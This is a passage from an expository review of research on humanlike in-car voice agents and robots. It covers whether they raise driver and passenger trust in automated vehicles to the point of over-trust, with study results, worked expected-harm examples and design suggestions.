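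In the bus experiments, neither the robot nor the speech affected how much participants blamed the pedestrian, so there is no sign that a humanlike assistant shifts blame onto the person hit. A humanlike assistant might still affect how other drivers treat the car. In *Humanization or Intellectualization*, Yu, Qu and Ge (2026) asked 347 drivers in China to imagine sharing the road with badly behaved self-driving cars. One car had a robot driver that was good at planning and self-control, and the other had one that could feel pride, fear and pain. When a car provoked them, for example by repeatedly braking and accelerating in front of them, drivers were angrier with the robot that was good at planning than with the one that had feelings (3.75 compared with 3.25 out of 5). They were also more inclined to honk or flash their lights at the planning robot's car.

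Nobody crashed in these scenarios, and Yu and colleagues did not include a car presented as having no mind. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether one car's feelings calmed the drivers or the other's planning abilities made its bad driving harder to excuse. The difference between the two still matters for crashes, because carmakers can present an agent as an expert or as a sensitive companion. People might be less angry at the companion, but they would not necessarily blame it less. In another of Joo's studies, people who believed more strongly that an AI could have emotions and a personality assigned more responsibility to it.

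## Whether raised trust becomes over-trust

Over-trust can be harmful even before a crash, because a driver who believes that a car almost never fails has less reason to watch it. A friendly agent could encourage this belief without improving the car's driving. Reassurance can help people who trust a reliable car too little, but it turns well-calibrated trust into over-trust.

### When it pays to watch the road

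In an example with invented numbers, a driver supervises a level 2 car. Watching a stretch of road takes 2 units of effort and boredom, and missing a failure does 5,000 units of harm on the same scale. The driving system fails on 1 stretch in 1,000, so leaving a stretch unwatched does 5 units of harm on average (5,000 ÷ 1,000). Watching is worth it because 2 units of effort and boredom are less than 5 units of expected harm.

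Suppose the agent's calm, confident voice then leads the driver to believe that the system fails on only 1 stretch in 5,000. The driver now expects to lose 1 unit per stretch by not watching and 2 by watching, and so picks up a phone. But the car still fails as often as before, so over 1,000 stretches the driver can expect to lose 5,000 units instead of the 2,000 lost by watching.

| Believed chance of failure | Apparent cost of not watching | Cost of watching | Driver's choice |
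|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 5 | 2 | Watch |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 | 2 | Watch |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 2 | Stop watching |

The driver's choice changes at 1 in 2,500, where the two options are equally bad. A driver who believes the chance is 1 in 2,000 trusts the car twice as much as it deserves but behaves no differently. A small rise in trust can therefore be more dangerous than a larger one if only the small rise takes the driver past the threshold. A questionnaire score can't show where that threshold lies.

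Experience corrects over-trust slowly. A driver who stops watching has about a 90% chance of getting through the next 100 stretches without a failure, and each stretch without one makes watching seem like wasted effort.

The example assumes that an attentive driver catches every failure. If the driver caught only half of them, watching would save 2.5 units on average and would barely be worthwhile. The driver may also ignore part of the 5,000 units because a cyclist would bear it. That is one reason level 2 drivers have to watch the road whether or not they think it is worthwhile.

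Level 3 automation is designed to let the driver look away from the road. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, a driver who trusts it will probably leave it on and monitor the road less. Over-trust at this level means becoming too sleepy or absorbed to take over, or ignoring the request to do so.

Over-reliance on driver assistance has contributed to several fatal collisions, according to DeGuzman's (2023) doctoral thesis on driver training. This claim concerns driver assistance in general, so it is not evidence that a humanlike agent played a part in any of the collisions.

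### A passenger with no controls

For a robotaxi passenger, who has no driving to supervise, over-trust matters at the few moments when there is a decision to make.

One such decision is whether to get into the car. A taxi service might operate in snow that its cars can't handle, or have a poor safety record, and an agent's fluency gives the passenger no information about either. A taxi company can add another firm's language model to its cars much more easily than it can build a reliable driving system, so passengers can learn little about a car's driving from how well its agent talks.

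A passenger who smells burning during the ride may have to decide whether to ask for a stop. Suppose the chance of a serious fault is 1 in 100, ignoring a serious fault does 5,000 units of harm, and an unnecessary stop does 20. The expected harm of staying quiet is 50 units, so asking for a stop is worthwhile. If an agent cheerfully says everything is fine, the passenger might lower their estimate of the chance to 1 in 500. The expected harm of staying quiet would then seem to be only 10 units, and the passenger would not ask for a stop.

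Passengers can also ignore a warning or leave off a seat belt because they think the car won't crash. Leaving off the belt is the clearest case of over-trust, because passengers would need its protection from other people's driving even if the car's driving system never made a mistake.

Researchers could test for over-trust by having an agent reassure passengers while a warning light is on, then recording how many fasten their belts, ask for a stop or refuse the next ride.

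### When the agent gets a third of the details wrong

Well-calibrated trust should fall when reliability falls. Researchers at Virginia Tech tested this in two simulator experiments on level 3 automated driving, published in 2023. Both used Nao and a similar humanoid robot, Milo, as agents. A reliable agent gave only correct information, while an unreliable one got one detail in three wrong.

The first experiment also varied how the agent explained itself. Fifteen people had reliable agents and fifteen had unreliable ones. On the first drive, the agent volunteered what was happening and why. On the second, a different robot said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more. The agents asked drivers to take over for events such as roadworks and fog, but drivers could decline.

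Drivers took longer to take over when the agent was unreliable (2.45 seconds) than when it was reliable (1.54 seconds, p = .037). The researchers suggest that these drivers were checking the road for themselves before acting. Checking is sensible when the agent is often wrong, but it takes time a driver may not have. Trust scores on the Jian questionnaire did not differ significantly with the agent's reliability (p = .17), although an experiment with 15 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference.

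People with the unreliable agent complied with significantly fewer takeover requests on the second drive (p = .035), but not on the first. The researchers concluded that full explanations made it harder for drivers to form appropriate trust, because drivers followed an unreliable agent as readily as a reliable one when it explained everything.

That conclusion rests on only 9 refusals out of 240 requests. The published statistics imply that on the second drive, four people with the unreliable agent declined a request and nobody with the reliable agent did. On the first drive, three people with the unreliable agent and two with the reliable agent declined. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about .10 for the second drive. The drive with full explanations also always came first, so people may have declined more on the second drive because they had already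 heard the unreliable agent make mistakes.

Compliance with takeover requests is an ambiguous measure of trust. A driver who declines to take over may distrust the agent that made the request, or may trust the car to manage without help. A driver who declines out of trust in the car is at risk of over-trust, but is counted as less trusting. In this experiment, the car avoided the obstacle even when the driver did nothing.

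The second experiment, reported in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023), tested whether mood changes how people respond to an unreliable agent. Forty-eight students drove with both a reliable and an unreliable robot. Before driving, they wrote for 12 minutes about a happy memory, an angry one or the previous day's events.

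Drivers rated the reliable robot as more intelligent, so they noticed the difference. But reliability had no significant effect on the Jian questionnaire, on cognitive trust or on how often drivers complied. The clearest effect on trust was on one statement about affective trust, that driver and agent had both made "considerable emotional investment" in working together. Happy drivers agreed with this more when the robot was reliable (2.91) than when it was unreliable (2.28). The researchers tested many statements and scales, so this result could be due to chance.

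The unchanged trust may not have been over-trust, because the unreliable robot's errors were mostly in the details. It might say that an obstacle was three miles ahead instead of a quarter of a mile, or warn of rain when there was fog. Drivers still had good reason to take over, and the driving system itself was no worse. A driver who thought less of the robot's intelligence but kept trusting the car may have judged both correctly. An error in the request itself, such as failing to ask for help at all, would be a much harder test of drivers' trust.

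Happy drivers also knew less about what was happening on the road. They scored 52% on questions about it, compared with 72% for angry drivers and 71% for neutral ones. This is only weak evidence that agents that cheer people up would make them less aware of the road, because the writing task did not significantly increase happiness and the agent had not caused the mood.

Both experiments show how drivers respond to an unreliable humanlike agent. Neither compared the robots with a plain voice, so they don't show whether the robots' human likeness made drivers more tolerant of the errors.

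### How quickly trust returns after a malfunction

Varying the reliability of the driving system is a more direct test of calibration. In a 2016 simulator experiment at Stanford, 42 drivers used either a more or a less capable automated car. Their self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the two. When another car cut in at the end, 8 of the 21 drivers in the more capable car did not intervene, compared with 4 of 21 in the other. More drivers therefore relied on the more capable car, as calibrated trust would predict, although the difference could be chance. Most drivers in both groups intervened, so over-reliance in a sudden emergency was not the norm.

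The Ulm University experiments mentioned earlier, in which trust recovered without an apology, also show how fast it can recover. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while riding in a simulated level 3 car on a motorway. In the second, 47 people did much the same with another game. Some of them experienced a malfunction in which the car switched from driving itself to a safe mode designed to stop it at the roadside. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre.

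| Group with a malfunction | Before it | Just after it | After the next manoeuvre | Later in the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, no explanation beforehand | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, explanation and practice beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

In the first experiment, trust returned to its earlier level after one successful overtaking manoeuvre, although nobody had repaired the car. By then, drivers had seen it malfunction in about one in five manoeuvres on the main drive, so a driver judging by frequency alone should have stayed wary for much longer.

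A more charitable explanation is that the drivers also learned that the car fails safely. A malfunction that only causes an unplanned stop should reduce trust less than one that sends the car into a barrier. The drivers may have decided that the car fails more often than they had thought, but that its failures are less harmful. The ratings don't show whether they reasoned this way or simply forgot.

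None of these experiments used a humanlike agent. An agent that reassured drivers after every fault could make their trust recover even faster, which would help after a one-off fault but would be dangerous if a sensor were failing.

### Tracing the claim that humanlike agents cause over-reliance

Hardin states that humanlike agents have been shown to increase drivers' over-reliance on automated features. If so, over-trust would be an established effect of these agents, not just a plausible one. Hardin's only reference for the claim is Ban and Jeon (2025), *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents*, which is a systematic review rather than an experiment. Ban and Jeon note that researchers differ in how they define anthropomorphism, build it into agents and assess it. These differences make it hard to combine the underlying experiments into one claim.

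To show that a humanlike agent leads to over-trust, an experiment would need to compare it with a similar agent that lacks the human cues, in a car that can't handle some situations. It would also need to record whether drivers with the humanlike agent were more likely to leave the car in control when they shouldn't. Each of the relevant experiments does only part of this.

*Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining* is one of the studies closest to this question. It compared a car that gave no feedback with one that reported its state in a computer-generated voice and one that did so through a projected humanoid co-driver. The researchers concluded that appropriate feedback can make drivers more willing to leave the automation in control in safety-critical situations. They wanted this greater reliance, because drivers lose the safety benefits of automation if they won't use it. It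 would be over-reliance only if the car couldn't handle the situation. In their main conclusion, they also attributed the effect to feedback, which the plain voice provided too, rather than to the humanoid figure.

*Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* compared a voice alone, a voice with a hologram and an interface with no human cues, all in a simulated highly automated car. This kind of comparison can isolate the effect of human likeness on trust. To find over-trust, researchers would also have to compare that trust with how often the car fails.

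Other evidence links trust to worse driving, but it doesn't involve humanlike agents. According to the review *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, Körber and colleagues showed that over-trust can impair takeovers. They influenced drivers' trust by giving them information beforehand. Zieger and colleagues cite an experiment by Manchon and colleagues in which ten minutes of automated driving increased trust, after which drivers glanced at the road less and spent more time on other activities. A humanlike agent might have the same effect if it raises trust.

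Humanlike agents raise trust less reliably than their supporters and critics tend to assume. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, a meta-analysis of 66 articles with 5,903 participants, found that humanlike interfaces raised trust by only 0.04 standard deviations on average, which was not significant. Auditory cues such as a human voice had a more positive effect (0.30) than visual ones (−0.48). An agent that doesn't raise trust can't cause over-trust by raising it, so a voice appears to be more of a concern than a face.

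An average close to zero can still conceal large effects in both directions. The meta-analysis suggests that older people's trust depended more on human likeness, so an agent that has no effect on a sceptical student might strongly affect a retired driver. Adding more human cues may also backfire. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* tested 84 participants with agents that called drivers by name, expressed emotions or did both. The hypothesis was that each feature alone would increase trust but that the two together might do harm. Participants whose agent did both were more likely to perceive it as having a mind that could feel.

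The strongest hint of over-reliance is the earlier level 3 finding that conversational agents left drivers less aware of the road, though no worse at taking over. The calmer heart rates of drivers with Iris after their crash are even weaker evidence, because those drivers had no chance to show whether they would have let the car drive for too long without intervening. Together, these experiments make it plausible, but do not show, that a humanlike agent can cause over-reliance in some drivers.

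### Conversation as a way to stay alert

A talking agent might also improve supervision by keeping the driver alert, since a drowsy driver is slow to notice a failure even if they distrust the car. In the earlier example, if conversation reduced the effort of watching from 2 units to 0.5, watching would still be worthwhile for a driver who wrongly believed the car failed on only 1 stretch in 5,000.

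*Small Talk, Big Impact?* studied passive fatigue on a test track, using a level 3 prototype car and an agent called Zoe. Participants watched videos for about 35 minutes while the car drove, then sat through repetitive laps with nothing to do. Near the end, Zoe talked with 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation. Everyone rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9.

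| Group | Start | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Zoe | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Without Zoe | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

Sleepiness fell by 1.12 points with Zoe and rose by 0.60 without, a statistically significant difference. Two minutes of talk reversed most of the drowsiness that had built up over 45 minutes. Drivers also looked around more while answering.

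The ratings came soon after the conversation, so they don't show how long the benefit lasted. Drivers received a takeover request on the final lap, but the researchers left their performance out of the analysis, which matters because a person can feel awake and still be unprepared to steer. The comparison group heard nothing, so a quiz, a radio programme or a plain voice might have worked as well as Zoe.

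*Small Talk, Big Impact?* describes an earlier experiment in which Mahajan and colleagues played drivers recorded hazard alerts, reminders and general conversation every three minutes during a half-hour level 3 drive in a simulator. Drivers were less sleepy than without the voice and had no microsleeps. A follow-up found that they were 39% more likely to take over successfully, which is better evidence of a safety benefit than sleepiness ratings alone. But because the recordings included hazard alerts, some of the improvement may have come from information about the road rather than the companionship of a voice.

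When Zoe first spoke, one driver instinctively touched the steering wheel, then relaxed on realising that it wasn't a takeover request. After many friendly interruptions, that driver might no longer reach for the wheel, even when the car does request a takeover. Using a distinctive sound only for takeover requests would reduce this risk.

A talking agent can give drivers a reason to watch the road by asking what they see, or a reason not to by telling them everything is under control. Researchers could separate these effects by giving drivers agents that talk equally often but either direct attention outside or offer reassurance, then measuring how well drivers catch a failure the car doesn't announce.

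### Making the agent less reassuring

Messages that make drivers comfortable don't always make them drive well. Zieger and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues that compared explanations of a car's actions. Drivers had the most trust and the least anxiety when told only why the car acted, but they drove most safely, and were most anxious, when told both how and why. A company that chose between these messages by asking drivers which they liked could easily choose the less safe one.

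One remedy for over-trust is for the agent to say how uncertain the driving system is. Studies of decision aids and driver assistance have found that continuous information about reliability helps people reach an appropriate level of trust. An agent that isn't connected to the driving system can only give a general warning, which doesn't help the driver know when to pay more attention.

The earlier example shows the value of a specific warning. Suppose a tenth of the stretches are difficult, with a failure on 1 in 125, and the rest are easy, with a failure on 1 in 4,500, so the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. If a warning identifies the difficult stretches, a driver who watches only those loses about 1.2 units per stretch on average, compared with 2 for watching every stretch and 5 for watching none. At level 2, the driver would still have to watch throughout, but could watch most closely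 on the difficult stretches.

The agent could give the same warning through its manner, by dropping the small talk and speaking more plainly when the car becomes less reliable. Some evidence suggests that tone affects both trust and attention. Zieger and colleagues cite work by Yoo and colleagues in which level 3 drivers had more trust and better awareness of the road with a submissive voice than with a dominant one. In manual driving, the dominant voice was better for awareness. So a voice can raise trust without making drivers less attentive, but which tone works best may depend on how automated the car is.

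A changing tone also creates a new way to over-trust the car. Drivers who learn that the agent sounds serious before trouble may take its cheerfulness as a sign that the road ahead is safe. If the driving system fails to recognise a difficult stretch, the agent will stay cheerful when drivers need to be alert. Designers could safely let drivers rely on the absence of warnings only if the warnings caught most failures.

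Explaining on demand has had mixed results. In the first Virginia Tech experiment, drivers found the agent that waited for questions more concise, and some liked the control it gave them. But 18 of the 30 preferred the agent that explained everything at once, and nine never asked for more information. Some said that having to ask could be dangerous when they had only seconds to take over. A short instruction during the event and an explanation afterwards would avoid that problem, though the later explanation can only influence trust on the next occasion.

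Telling drivers about the car's limits beforehand may do more to prevent disappointment than over-trust. In the second Ulm experiment, people who had learned why the car might malfunction and practised with a malfunction did not trust it significantly less at the start than the others (5.19 compared with 5.33). The preparation mainly protected their trust when the malfunction came. DeGuzman notes that research has found mixed results on whether knowing the limitations of driver assistance changes trust and reliance, and that there may be too many limitations for drivers to remember.

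A designer can also require attention directly, without trying to change trust. In the same Ulm experiment, a beep sounded every minute, and drivers had to look at the road and touch the wheel. Their trust still rose to around 6 out of 7 during the drive. The experiment did not test whether the beeps improved safety, but requiring attention suits a supervising driver, who has to watch the road however much they trust the car. A humanlike agent could make such checks less irritating, for example by asking about a road sign the driver has just passed, provided that it doesn't accept an answer from a driver who hasn't looked up.
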